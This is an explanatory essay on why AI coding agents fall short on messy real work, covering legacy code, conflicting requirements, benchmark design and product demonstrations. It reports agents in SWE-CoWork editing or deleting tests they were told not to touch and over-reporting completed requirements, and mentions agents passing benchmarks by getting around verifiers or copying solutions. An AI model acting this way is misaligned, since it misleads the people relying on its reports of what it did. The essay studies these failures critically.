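Researchers can't easily test agents on the systems where missing knowledge matters most, because companies rarely publish them. Public COBOL programs differ from those that banks run. *Spec2COBOLRot* uses AI agents to degrade clean COBOL programs until they resemble real ones. This could reproduce tangled code and outdated specifications, but it could hardly reproduce everything that comes to depend on a program over thirty years, or the people who operate it.

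Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents, which is the closest thing to broad evidence on private code. Reviewers may have been supplying knowledge that the agents lacked, or the agents' code may simply have been worse.

Migration, which means rewriting a program in another language while keeping its behaviour, has attracted more tests. It suits agents in one respect, because the old program still runs and they can give both versions the same input and compare the results. *Code Migration* (2026), from the outside evaluator Vals AI, tests whether models can migrate working programs. In late October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.8%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.7%. Vals AI has since revised the tests, so the differences between these models mean little, but all three fell well short of a full score even with a working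 program to copy.

The old program can also make up for missing tests. Lingamneni (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, ran COBOL programs and their Java translations side by side on ordinary computers, with mocks (simple stand-ins) for the parts they normally connect to. An agent searched for inputs that would take the programs down new paths. When it got stuck, another step identified the condition blocking it. The tests reached 91.9% of the branches (points where a program can go one way or another) in a COBOL program similar to a company's production code, and nearly all the branches in two open-source programs. The Java matched the COBOL in every test that the method accepted.

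The programs had between 430 and 4,114 lines, which is small for a legacy system. The missed 8.1% of branches may also matter disproportionately, because the hardest paths to reach can include rare cases for which somebody once added a special rule. Comparing two programs also cannot reveal a third program that reads their output. For the customer records, this method could show that the new database returns the same data as the old one even though the nightly job fails.

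The remaining evidence comes from companies that sell AI tools or models. Factory, which sells coding agents, tested models on fixing bugs, writing new code and migrating programs in old languages. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 42.5%, and several stronger models have appeared since. Agents succeeded fairly often at migrating Fortran, an old language for scientific computing, to C++, but rarely at migrating COBOL to Java, Rust or C++. Factory concludes that the difficulty depends on the target language, because agents can check their work in a language they know well. But C++ was a target for both Fortran and COBOL, so something about the COBOL programs or their tests must matter too.

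Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* reports a success from September 2026. The French AI company converted 40,000 lines of Fortran to C++ for a European energy operator. The program simulates underground reservoirs and had no test suite or central documentation. Mistral first built a system to compare the numerical results of the two versions, then had agents document the old code, and kept people involved to review the work. Companies prefer to publicise projects that went well, so this case shows that such a migration is possible but not how often one succeeds. A simulator is also a favourable case because its correct results depend largely on physics and much less on old agreements with customers.

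OpenAI has built two tests. In one, models write a SQLite-compatible database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages. In the other, they migrate COBOL programs without changing what the programs do. SQLite is public and widely used, so a model doesn't need to know any company's private history to build the database engine.

### What agents can recover

New employees lack most of this knowledge too, and companies still hire them. Agents have a large advantage at the start because they read fast. At three seconds a line, a person would need about 33 hours to read Mistral's simulator once, and about 23 working weeks to read an average project in the developer trial. Agents can also search old emails, change logs and bug reports that no newcomer would have the patience to read. This mostly solves the problem of knowledge that is written down but hard to find, if the company gives agents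 access to the right places. In the customer-records task, an agent that could search every server would have a good chance of finding the nightly job.

Agents can write down what they learn, as Mistral's did. In *LegacyCodeBench*, Nikita and Thiyagarajan M (2026) had five models document 200 real COBOL programs, then ran each program to check the documents' claims about what it does. Their employer, Kalmantic Labs, reports that scores ranged from 86% to 92% and fell by at most 9% on the most complex programs. Two of the models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models would probably do better. Factory's Fortran results also suggest that agents find writing in an old language harder than understanding it.

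This kind of documentation recovers rules that exist only in code, such as the billing program's rule of skipping customers whose numbers begin with 9. A test run can confirm the rule but not the reason for it. An agent that adds a plausible guess about the reason may do harm, because the next reader will take it as fact. If the people who made the decision have left and no record survives, the reason may be impossible to recover.

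Where those people are still around, the company can give agents records of past decisions. The clerk's sentence about the corrected addresses, if written down, would prevent a mistake on every later job, even after she retired. An agent could even interview her, or go through old code reviews and list the objections that keep coming up. But somebody has to decide which of many thousands of facts to record, and people often don't realise something needs explaining until a newcomer gets it wrong. The records also need updating, or they will stop matching the code, as the old specifications did, though agents could do much of that work cheaply.

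Tacit knowledge is the hardest kind to hand over. Experts can turn some of it into rules, as the maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's merge criteria did, but this is slow. A model can also learn unstated rules from examples of work that experts accepted and rejected. That requires many examples, and there may be none for a system that a company replaces only once in thirty years. The practical substitute is to let the expert see results early, for example by running the nightly job on a test copy and showing the clerk the invoices.

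This takes up the time of the people who know the system. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* says that agents can finish modernisations in months, but that change management, the work of preparing an organisation for a new system and moving it over, still determines how fast projects go. Anthropic sells the agents, so the claim about months deserves some caution, but it has little to gain from saying that change management slows projects down.

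## Requirements that interact

An agent can know everything relevant about a system and still fail because two requirements conflict, even if each would be easy to meet alone. Suppose the agent on the customer-records job has found the nightly job and talked to the billing clerk. It has also learned that a colleague in marketing wants the new, cleaner format and has built a report that reads it. The nightly job can read only the old format. If the agent converts the file, the invoices fail, and if it leaves the file alone, the report fails.

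Requirements interact when the way an agent meets one changes what it takes to meet another.

### Lists, chains and interactions

Many jobs have a long list of requirements that don't interact. The manager might also want a comment at the top of the script, a log of skipped rows and a short email at the end. The agent could forget any of these, but adding the comment later would not affect the email. Missing documentation, one of the five types of failure that METR counted in agents' code, can usually be fixed without affecting the other requirements.

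When requirements interact, later work can undo earlier work that was correct. This differs from a long chain of steps, where each step needs the result of the one before. For example, if an agent has to choose an export, convert it and then compare the row counts, an early mistake spoils everything after it, but converting the file can't turn the right export into the wrong one.

Each option for keeping both programs running adds requirements that were not on the original list. The agent could write two files, one in each format, but then if a salesperson corrects an address in one, the other must change too. It could generate the old-format file from the new one every evening, but then the new file would have to keep the closed accounts, which billing needs and marketing doesn't want. It could generate both files from the database, but that would have to finish before the nightly job starts.

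### What an average score hides

Independent requirements follow the same arithmetic as the duties in Wong's workdays. If an agent meets each of ten requirements 90% of the time, its chance of meeting all ten is

$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$$

A benchmark that reports the share of requirements met would give this agent 90%, although the agent finishes only about one job in three. Stripe, a payments company, found a similar gap when it tested coding agents on payment integrations. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check (Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*).

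The 35% figure assumes that the requirements are independent. If they aren't, an agent that meets 90% of requirements on average could finish anywhere from none of the jobs to 90% of them. It finishes 90% if all its failures are in the same jobs, for example because it completely misunderstands one job in ten and does the rest perfectly. It finishes none if it misses exactly one requirement in every job, which can easily happen when requirements interact. Suppose eight of the ten requirements are simple, the ninth is that a file must be in the old format, and the tenth is that the same file must be in the new format. An agent that always picks one of the two formats meets nine of the ten requirements on every run but never finishes the job.

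Dependence between requirements can also raise the success rate. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark where agents with different information have to work out how to communicate, teams cut wires with the help of a manual. They succeeded 79% of the time when they had to make one cut. If cuts were independent, teams would succeed at five 31% of the time, but they did so 52% of the time. *Sanzaru* attributes the difference to teams reusing a way of communicating once they have worked it out. But averaging over strong and weak models could also produce this result. If half the models always made a cut correctly and the other half did so 58% of the time, the average would still be 79% for one cut and would be 53% for five, even with no reuse.

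*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found both effects in 15 models. Models followed a single instruction about 72% of the time, but when given eight, they followed each one only 41% of the time. Adding instructions therefore made the others harder to follow, possibly because particular instructions interfere with each other or because models lose track of long lists. Models followed all eight in 5.7% of cases, compared with the less than 0.1% expected if failures were independent. Successes therefore cluster heavily, probably in part because some models are much better than others. Multiplying average success rates is a useful reminder that partial scores can overstate how often an agent will finish a task, but it doesn't predict that rate well.

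### When one fix undoes another

Interaction also makes repairs take longer. Suppose an agent starts with $n$ unmet requirements and each fix breaks, on average, $q$ others that it had already met. If $q$ is below one, the average number of fixes it needs is

$$\frac{n}{1-q}$$

An agent with five unmet requirements needs five fixes if the requirements don't interact. If half of the fixes break another requirement, it needs ten, and if four in five do, it needs 25. When each fix breaks one other requirement on average, the agent makes no progress. This happens to an agent that keeps switching the customer file between the two formats, and it can make progress only by considering both requirements together. The formula also assumes that the agent notices what it has broken, but it might not notice the problem with the invoices until the next morning.

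Software projects have this problem when several people or agents work in parallel. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studies code changes that work separately and merge without textual conflicts, but fail hidden tests once combined. For instance, one agent might change a function to return prices in cents while another writes new code that expects euros. *CooperBench* (2026) has over 600 tasks in which two agents build different features that may conflict. Pairs of agents had success rates 30% lower on average than a single agent that built both features. The single agent faced the same interactions, so the drop measures the effect of having to coordinate. It suggests that interactions do more damage when no one agent is responsible for both features. The benchmark dates from January, so the agents it tested are old.

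Giving an agent requirements one at a time can also change what it prioritizes. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared models that received all their instructions at once with models that edited their code over several turns. The models that worked in turns followed more instructions, but their code was not consistently more likely to work. The researchers suggest that a model that writes everything at once tends to preserve the program's overall correctness, while one that works in turns makes targeted revisions to satisfy the newest instruction. That would fit the pilot study by Brehme and colleagues, whose agent broke working code more often when a user kept asking for changes.

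### A simulated software company

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models on 101 development assignments, each in a different real code repository. The agent gets a brief of about 200 words and eight hours to work. It joins a simulated company where a language model plays 26 colleagues, who each know only part of what the agent needs. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the requirements are spread over about six colleagues on average, and the reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files. To complete an assignment, the agent has to meet every requirement without breaking anything that already worked.

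| Model | Tests of new features passed | Assignments completed (of 101) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, given all requirements at the start | almost 79% | 8 |

Missing information explains part of the failure. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always put its first question to the right person, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague asked it to wait, it failed to follow up in 153 of 450 cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent no messages at all. But information alone was not enough, as the last row of the table shows. With a full list of requirements, GPT-6 Astra's test pass rate rose by about 16 points, but it completed no more assignments than it did without the list. Claude Opus 5.5 also failed to meet requirements it already knew about, which accounted for 56% of the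 failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement.

The number of requirements might be enough to explain the low completion rate, without any special difficulty with interacting requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done, or about eight per assignment, and 69% of them passed their tests. If each assignment had eight independent requirements with a 69% chance each, the model would complete about 5% of assignments, which is close to its actual 7%. This calculation is rough because it leaves out requirements that the model never reported as done.

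Many of the conflicts in SWE-CoWork are simpler. Antipov (2026) reports in *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач* that some documents describe decisions the company later rejected, and others contradict the developers' chats. The agent can resolve these conflicts by finding out which record is current. That would not resolve the conflict between the invoices and the marketing report, because the company wants both.

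In 94 assignments, the instructions explicitly forbade changes to existing tests, but the agent changed or deleted test code in 15 of them. This result may involve a true interaction between requirements, because a new feature that alters how a program behaves can make an old test fail, and editing the test is the quickest way to get rid of the failure. The published counts don't show how often this was the reason.

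### Would human teams meet the same standard?

Human teams rarely deliver 3,000 lines of faultless code on the first attempt. They usually release a version and then fix the faults that colleagues or users report. Even after such revisions, the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had previously merged. A human team given the same short brief, and one attempt without feedback from the hidden tests, might well complete only a small share of the SWE-CoWork assignments. The team would also need more than eight hours, because people write code far more slowly than agents. The 8% is therefore weak evidence that agents are worse than people at this kind of work, but it suggests that an employer can't expect a finished result without further checking.

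Agents look worse when judged on how accurately they report their progress. If a team has done 80% of a project and lists what remains, a manager can plan around the gaps. But almost a third of the requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as done failed their tests, and on one project it declared the work complete while its own notes still listed eight unresolved tasks. Human teams overstate their progress too, and Xuan's figures don't show how agents and human teams compare. A missing feature is often a minor problem if the manager knows about it, but she may release the product without it if she believes it is finished.

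### Everyday tasks in disordered folders

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical task comes with 188 files, including old emails, receipts and saved web pages, some of them out of date. The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses, 53,100 runs in total. A run passes only if it meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of its runs. It passed all three attempts at the same settings on 48.8% of tasks.

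In one task, the agent has to pick a restaurant for four friends. One friend is allergic to shellfish and another to sesame, they want to spend no more than usual, and the organiser has to be back online by 8:45. One restaurant costs £38 each, but a 13.5% service charge raises that to £43, which is over budget. Another has a free table, but at a branch too far away. The right choice fits the budget only with a £20 voucher that requires at least £80 of food. Ordering less could therefore raise the bill, since £79 of food would cost £79 before service, while £80 of food would cost £60.

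The agents handled these interactions well, choosing the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs (98%), but only 152 runs passed. In 331 runs, the only fault was that the note did not name all the files behind the decision. The user had asked for those files to be named, so the criterion is reasonable, but omitting one scored zero, the same as sending four people to a closed restaurant. When Koc and colleagues stopped grading most tasks on naming sources and spotting outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%. Combining partial credit with blockers, as Pigott's benchmark does, avoids treating all faults alike. Nearly half of Pigott's tasks also come with deliberately lazy, adversarial or alternative solutions, which the grader must classify correctly.

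Across all ShellBench runs, 15.7% failed at least one safety criterion, with rates ranging from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even among runs that met every correctness criterion, about 10% failed on safety. In one task, the agent must use a private calendar entry to choose a time for a clinic appointment without revealing the entry in its reply.

The 15.7% is probably a poor measure of harm. Some failures could cost somebody money, as in a task about freight bills where 40% of runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. But in the publicly released tasks, the safety criterion that agents failed most often (in 79.5% of runs) requires a plan that keeps a child's school pickup covered and includes a work call only if somebody else can collect the child. An answer that never mentions the pickup also fails, so the count mixes dangerous plans with incomplete ones. The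 automatic judge was also too strict at times. People who rechecked a sample of its decisions agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures it had found.

### When no result satisfies everyone

Some requirements are impossible to meet together. *SEIF* (2026), which describes a method for training models to follow instructions, counts requirements as conflicting only if no output could satisfy all of them. A request for one sentence in three paragraphs is a conflict, while a very tight word limit is only difficult to meet. By this test, the customer-records job has no conflict as long as the agent can write two files. It would have one if both programs had to read the same file and nobody was allowed to change either program.

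An agent might overlook a conflict between requirements and break the invoices, or it might report a conflict that doesn't exist because it never thought of writing two files. The second mistake is hard to rule out, because confirming that a conflict is real requires showing that every possible solution fails.

*ConInstruct* (2025) sorts models' responses to conflicting instructions into three groups: ignoring the conflict and answering, asking the user to clarify, and resolving the conflict without asking and then answering. Asking is usually best when the conflict is serious and somebody is available, because an agent has no authority to decide whether billing matters more than marketing. If the agent has to act overnight with nobody to ask, it should keep the old format, since a late marketing report is easier to fix than a failed invoice run. It should also tell the manager that the report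 won't work and why.

The usual scoring methods give an agent no credit for reporting that requirements conflict. Suppose two of ten requirements conflict, and two agents each drop the same one and meet the other nine. Even if only the second agent explains why, both would get 90% under average scoring and zero under an all-or-nothing rule. To reward the second agent, a grader has to check separately whether it reported the conflict.

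## Why benchmarks are cleaner than the work they represent

A benchmark task with conflicting requirements needs an extra check, which its designer can avoid building by making sure the requirements never conflict. Most other complications also take effort to include, and a benchmark without them is cheaper to run and easier to trust.

### What each reason removes

| Reason for a clean design | What designers do | What disappears |
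|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring | Choose tasks whose results a program can check | Goals that depend on judgement, or that the requester settles only after seeing a result |
| Repeatable conditions | Freeze the files, websites and software | Changes during the work |
| Fair comparison | Restore the same starting state for every agent | Mistakes with lasting consequences |
| Proof that the task can be solved | Put everything the solution needs into the environment | Missing knowledge and true conflicts |
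| Low cost | Keep tasks short and simulate other people or leave them out | Long projects, colleagues and expert review |
| Privacy | Use public code or invent a company | Private legacy systems and their history |

Bercovich would reject a task such as making a game more fun, because grading it is subjective. Human judges would be slower and might disagree.

Tasks on live websites soon go out of date. *WebForge* (2026) reports that nearly half the original tasks in Mind2Web, a benchmark based on real websites, became outdated within two years. *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests agents that wait for something to happen, uses artificial websites because researchers can't schedule events on Instagram or YouTube, and to avoid burdening real sites with test traffic. Even a benchmark of old code can depend on the outside world. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists 16 of the 500 tasks as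 excluded because they didn't run reliably, for example because a test needed network access.

The artificial websites in *Fara-1.5* (2026) restore their database between runs, so agents can safely attempt steps that would be irreversible elsewhere.

In robotics, simulators usually pause while the model thinks, so server speed doesn't affect the score. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that on one benchmark the standard limits allowed 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, while the model averaged 55 minutes of computing. The researchers also built a simulated home that didn't pause. There, the model correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner stayed on about 90 seconds too long and the egg charred.

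Privacy and cost are both reasons to build benchmarks around invented companies. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 accounting tasks at ten such companies. No client has to share its books, and no model can have memorised the documents. But the experts who worked on each company, 14 on average, kept a register of every contradiction they had planted in its files, and nobody has such a list for a real company.

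Designers can restore some of the mess of real tasks while keeping the benchmark controlled. *WebForge*, for instance, adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to its artificial websites. It is much harder to include a question that nobody can answer, because the designer would have to decide what counts as a good response.

### A company built before its tasks

A benchmark usually gives an agent the files it needs, so the agent doesn't have to find them. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured how much this helps. The researchers took historical records donated by a real company, rewrote them to hide its identity, and used them to build a fictional drug maker, PharmaCo. They set up PharmaCo first, including what each employee could see on a given date. Two experts, each with over ten years in the industry, then wrote eight tasks based on events that had happened at the real company.

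For each task, each expert also put together the kind of folder that an ordinary benchmark would provide. They could choose from the company's files but not add or edit anything, and they chose a median of nine items. In one condition, agents got this folder. In the other, they got everything the employee could see, which was 775 files for two of the positions. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted every task four times in each condition, and a grader scored their work on 72 criteria.

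| | Folder chosen by an expert | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria whose evidence the agent read | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria met when the agent had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

The share of criteria met was 8.7 percentage points lower with all the files (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6), mainly because agents more often failed to find the evidence. With all the files, they met 84.2% of the criteria whose evidence they had read and 23.2% of the others. If they had found the evidence as often as they did in the experts' folders, they would have met

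$$0.904\times 0.842+0.096\times 0.232\approx 0.78$$

of the criteria, slightly more than they met with the folders. This assumes that agents would have used the evidence they missed as well as the evidence they found, which may be too generous if the hardest criteria also had the best-hidden evidence.

When an expert has chosen the files in a folder, an agent also learns from that selection which files matter. On the customer-records job, an agent would almost certainly open the nightly job's configuration file if it were one of nine files, but might never open it if it were one of 775.

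Only the materials changed between the two conditions, so this is good evidence about the effect of choosing them, but it doesn't measure the effect of messy work as a whole. The agents got the same instructions in both conditions, and nobody edited a file while the agents worked. Reviewers had also checked that the employee's files contained enough evidence for every criterion, and the researchers filled the one gap they found, so neither condition tested knowledge that nobody had written down. The comparison may also exaggerate the difficulty for an experienced employee, who would already know where to look. With only eight tasks from one company, the true drop could be as small as one point.

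Having experts choose the files can also make a task harder. On one task, agents did 13 points worse with the experts' folders, even though they found the evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that agents needed to understand the evidence. On another task, one expert's folder at first lacked a document that all 14 criteria depended on, but a check caught the omission before the runs began.

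Swapping one expert's folder for the other's changed the share of criteria met by an average of 6.6 points, about a third of the gap between the best and worst agents when they had all the files. The folders also narrowed Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 from 14.2 points to 7.7, probably because they made skill at finding evidence less important.

### Guarantees that a real client can't give

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania et al., 2026) includes much more of the mess of real work, and the paper explains why it doesn't include more. The benchmark gives a coding agent a business's handbooks, spreadsheets, emails and call recordings, and asks it to build a customer-service agent. In some tasks, a simulated client has requirements that appear in no document, or the company's software doesn't work as documented. Simulated customers then test the customer-service agent. Agents built by Claude Opus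 5, the best-performing model, passed 23.9% of these tests, compared with 82.2% for agents built by an expert who knew the answers.

The researchers say they traded realism for control "by design". Every rule appears in at least one document or is known to the client, they audited the records for consistency, and every test has a known right outcome. They argue that they couldn't grade the work without these guarantees, but real clients can't offer them. The researchers acknowledge that the job also includes noticing gaps in a specification, which they don't measure. Their simulated client is also a single person whose requirements never change.

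In one run, the builder searched three times for a missing memo about a minimum funding amount, decided the gap was "inherent to the task", and submitted its work. The client would have supplied the figure, $2,500, if the builder had asked. On a real project, the memo might be lost and the client might not remember the figure. The builder would then have to find a safe way to proceed without it. This benchmark can't test that because every missing figure is available somewhere.

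### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

The need for a checkable result may also affect which jobs get benchmarks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. It used a language model to classify a sample of the tasks by field of work and skill.

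Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the fields and 85.4% of the skills. A single task is enough to cover a category, so these figures overstate the coverage. Most of the effort went into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management received 1.4% of the benchmark tasks, although 88% of its work was classified as digital. Law received 0.3% and architecture and engineering 0.7%, although about 70% of the work in each is digital. Among skills, the benchmarks concentrated on getting information and working with computers, and largely neglected dealing with other people.

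Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that designers favour work that is easy to describe and check. This is plausible, but they didn't test it against other explanations. For example, benchmark designers are often programmers who know their own field best, and companies may want coding benchmarks because they sell coding agents. Benchmarks such as *APEX-Accounting* have since filled some of the gaps. Programming is also useful in many other jobs, so the focus on software is less of a distortion than it appears from the employment figures.

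### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Benchmark makers also have reasons to make their tasks harder than ordinary work. If current models solve nearly everything, the benchmark can't measure the next ones, and a low top score attracts attention. (Companies choosing tasks for a demonstration have the opposite incentive, and METR picked its messiness factors partly because it expected them to trouble agents.)

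According to Bercovich, many task authors start with instructions that work and remove words until the model fails. The agent then has to guess what the grader checks for, even though the instructions may resemble a manager's vague request. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes an expert review that found five of 58 automatic verdicts wrong. All five failed an agent on a task whose description omitted details that were in the accepted solution.

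A benchmark's overall score can also depend heavily on how many tasks of each kind its designers include. In *τ^τ-Bench*, 35 of the 53 tasks concern banking, where Claude Opus 5's agents passed only 5.9% of the tests. They passed between 48% and 73% in the other three fields. The overall score was 23.9%, but it would be about 46% if each field counted equally. Banking has far more rules to learn, and it may well be the most realistic of the four fields.

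Selecting tasks that models fail also selects faulty tasks. Suppose a fault makes 5% of the proposed tasks impossible, and current models never solve 20% of the sound ones. If the designer keeps only unsolved tasks, the faulty share rises to

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.20}\approx 0.21$$

If better models fail only 5% of the sound tasks, the same rule produces a benchmark in which 51% of the tasks are faulty.

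*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audited the records behind Terminal-Bench 3. Bercovich is a co-author, so this was partly an audit by the benchmark's own contributors. Of the 639 tasks with scores, 125 had never been solved honestly.

| What the audit found | Unsolved tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution worked, and no other fault was visible | 78 |
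| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Technical faults caused at least half of the agents' failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by getting around the verifier | 4 |
| The records didn't establish that the task could be solved | 21 |

On one task, all 18 attempts ended in a technical failure before the agent did any substantial work. A leaderboard would show the same 0% for this task as for one where agents worked at length and got the answer wrong.

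The audit found a specific problem with 26 of the unsolved tasks, or 21%. Including the 21 uncertain tasks raises the share to 38%, though some of those may be sound. The 78 that passed the checks may also include faulty tasks, because the reference solution had run only once for 53 of them, and a verifier that accepts the reference solution might still reject other correct ones. Still, most of the unsolved tasks passed, so faults alone probably don't explain why agents failed.

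Faults can be more common among the tasks that strong models keep failing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

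OpenAI's finding seems to conflict with METR's study, in which maintainers would have merged a failing change for only one of 27 issues. But OpenAI reviewed only problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve, where faults should be most common. METR's maintainers could also reject a change for poor quality even if the test it failed was unfair.

Faulty tasks can also raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In at least one case, the tests required a detail that the task description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. A model trained on the solution can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail.

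OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, although the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If that estimate is right, at least about 10 of those 80 points came from broken tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' own change histories.

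## Why product demonstrations keep to the happy path

OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because every task and test was on record, but a product demonstration usually leaves only a video of the run the company chose to show. Benchmark designers leave out complications mostly to make scoring easy and fair. Companies also have commercial reasons to leave them out of demonstrations.

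### What the happy path is

In software testing, the happy path is how a task runs when every input is as expected and nothing goes wrong. In an online shop, the item is in stock, the customer types a valid address and the bank accepts the card. Programmers usually test this path early, since the shop is useless without it. But the test doesn't show what happens when the bank's reply arrives twice, or when someone else buys the last item during the payment.

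Every step can be real in a demonstration that keeps to the happy path. This distinguishes it from a fake, in which a company pretends that its product did something it didn't do, for example by having a hidden person steer the robot. Suppose a company films its agent converting customer records from a folder with one export, for a named department, with no nightly job that depends on the old file. The agent really writes the script and the script works, but the film still misleads a viewer whose own folder holds two exports.

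The happy path also differs from a clean task, because it describes what happens during a run rather than how the task was set up. An agent given the manager's messy request might pick the right export by luck and save its result under a new name, so nothing breaks. A video of that run would look just like one of an agent that knew what it was doing.

### The incentive to leave out hard cases

The argument that companies will show clean tasks rests on four premises:

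1. The presenter picks the task.
2. The audience cannot see what the presenter left out.
3. A visible failure costs the company more than an extra difficulty earns it.
4. Messy work is slow, private and hard to judge on a screen.

If all four are true, demonstrations will be cleaner than ordinary work even if nobody at the company intends to deceive anyone. Each is only partly true in practice.

Companies normally choose which tasks to demonstrate, though some try unfamiliar ones beforehand. *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's robotics team prepared for an earlier launch by asking a two-armed robot to do things it had never done, with objects it had never seen. The team still decided what to show the public after this internal check. By July 2026 the company had specifically trained its newer model for the tasks in its videos,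 according to a news article quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*. The training combined video examples, simulations and sessions in which people controlled the robots remotely.

Viewers can find out what a demonstration film omitted if the company releases the product. In February 2026, Anthropic published the source code of a compiler that its agents had written. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Lattner was generally impressed but thought that design and judgement become more important as AI automates coding. Only Google DeepMind's robotics partners have access to its latest robot model, so outsiders cannot examine it in the same way.

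Whether an extra difficulty is worth showing depends on the odds. Let $q$ be the agent's chance of success on the clean version of a task and $p$ its chance on the messy version. Suppose a success is worth $V$ to the company, a public failure costs $L$, and succeeding at the messy version brings a bonus of $B$. In a live demonstration, the messy version is the better choice only if

$$pB > (q-p)(V+L)$$

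With $q$ at 90% and $p$ at 30%, the bonus would have to be more than twice $V + L$. The bonus is probably far smaller, because viewers often can't see the difficulty. An agent that finds the right figures among 775 files produces the same spreadsheet as one that received nine files from an expert.

When a company records a demonstration, it can discard the failed takes. An agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time needs 3.3 takes on average to produce a success, which is little effort for an impressive film. Companies can therefore show hard tasks, but viewers then see the agent succeed at something it usually fails to do.

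Messy work is hard to demonstrate. A bank is unlikely to let a supplier film its old billing system, and an audience won't watch an agent work for two weeks. Only someone who knows the company could see that an agent had converted the wrong export. Still, companies can make messy work public. Anthropic let Claude run a shop for months and described how it lost money on tungsten cubes. But Anthropic presented the shop as an experiment, and a company trying to sell a shopkeeping agent might have told the story differently.

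### From 90% to 42%

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of clean tasks and 30% of messy ones. The seller demonstrates it on clean tasks, so a buyer who takes the demonstration as typical expects a success rate of about 90%. But 80% of the buyer's own work is messy. The success rate the buyer gets is

$$0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.3=0.42$$

or 42%. Out of a hundred jobs, the agent fails at 58, and 56 of those are messy. These figures are invented, but the calculation works for any mixture. If only 20% of the buyer's work were messy, the agent would succeed at 78% of it, and the demonstration would be a tolerable guide.

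The demonstration can also lead the buyer to choose the wrong product. A rival agent that succeeds on 80% of clean tasks and 50% of messy ones would look worse in a demonstration, yet it would complete 56% of this buyer's work. Upgrades can mislead in the same way. If the seller raises the first agent's success on clean tasks from 90% to 99%, its demonstrations will hardly ever fail, but the buyer's overall rate will rise by less than two points. The same nine-point gain on messy tasks would raise the overall rate by about seven points, but demonstrations on clean tasks would not show it.

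### Silence as bad news

Buyers know that sellers choose what to show, so they could treat a seller's silence about hard cases as a bad sign. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that such scepticism should force sellers to reveal nearly everything.

Suppose five companies sell agents that succeed on 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of messy tasks. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five figures, but not which company has which. If every company stays silent, buyers can only assume the average, 50%, so the best company gains by publishing its 90%. The average of the four silent companies is now 40%, which gives the company with 70% a reason to publish. That lowers the average to 30%, so the company with 50% publishes, and then the one with 30% does too. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers can infer that its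 figure is 10%.

Economists call this process unravelling. It stops early if proof is expensive. Suppose a credible test costs as much as a company would earn by appearing 25 points more successful. The two best companies still publish, but the one with 50% would be left with the equivalent of 25% after paying for the test, so it does better by staying silent and letting buyers assume 30%. A test of messy work would be expensive because it needs realistic surroundings and expert judges, and because each buyer's work is messy in different ways.

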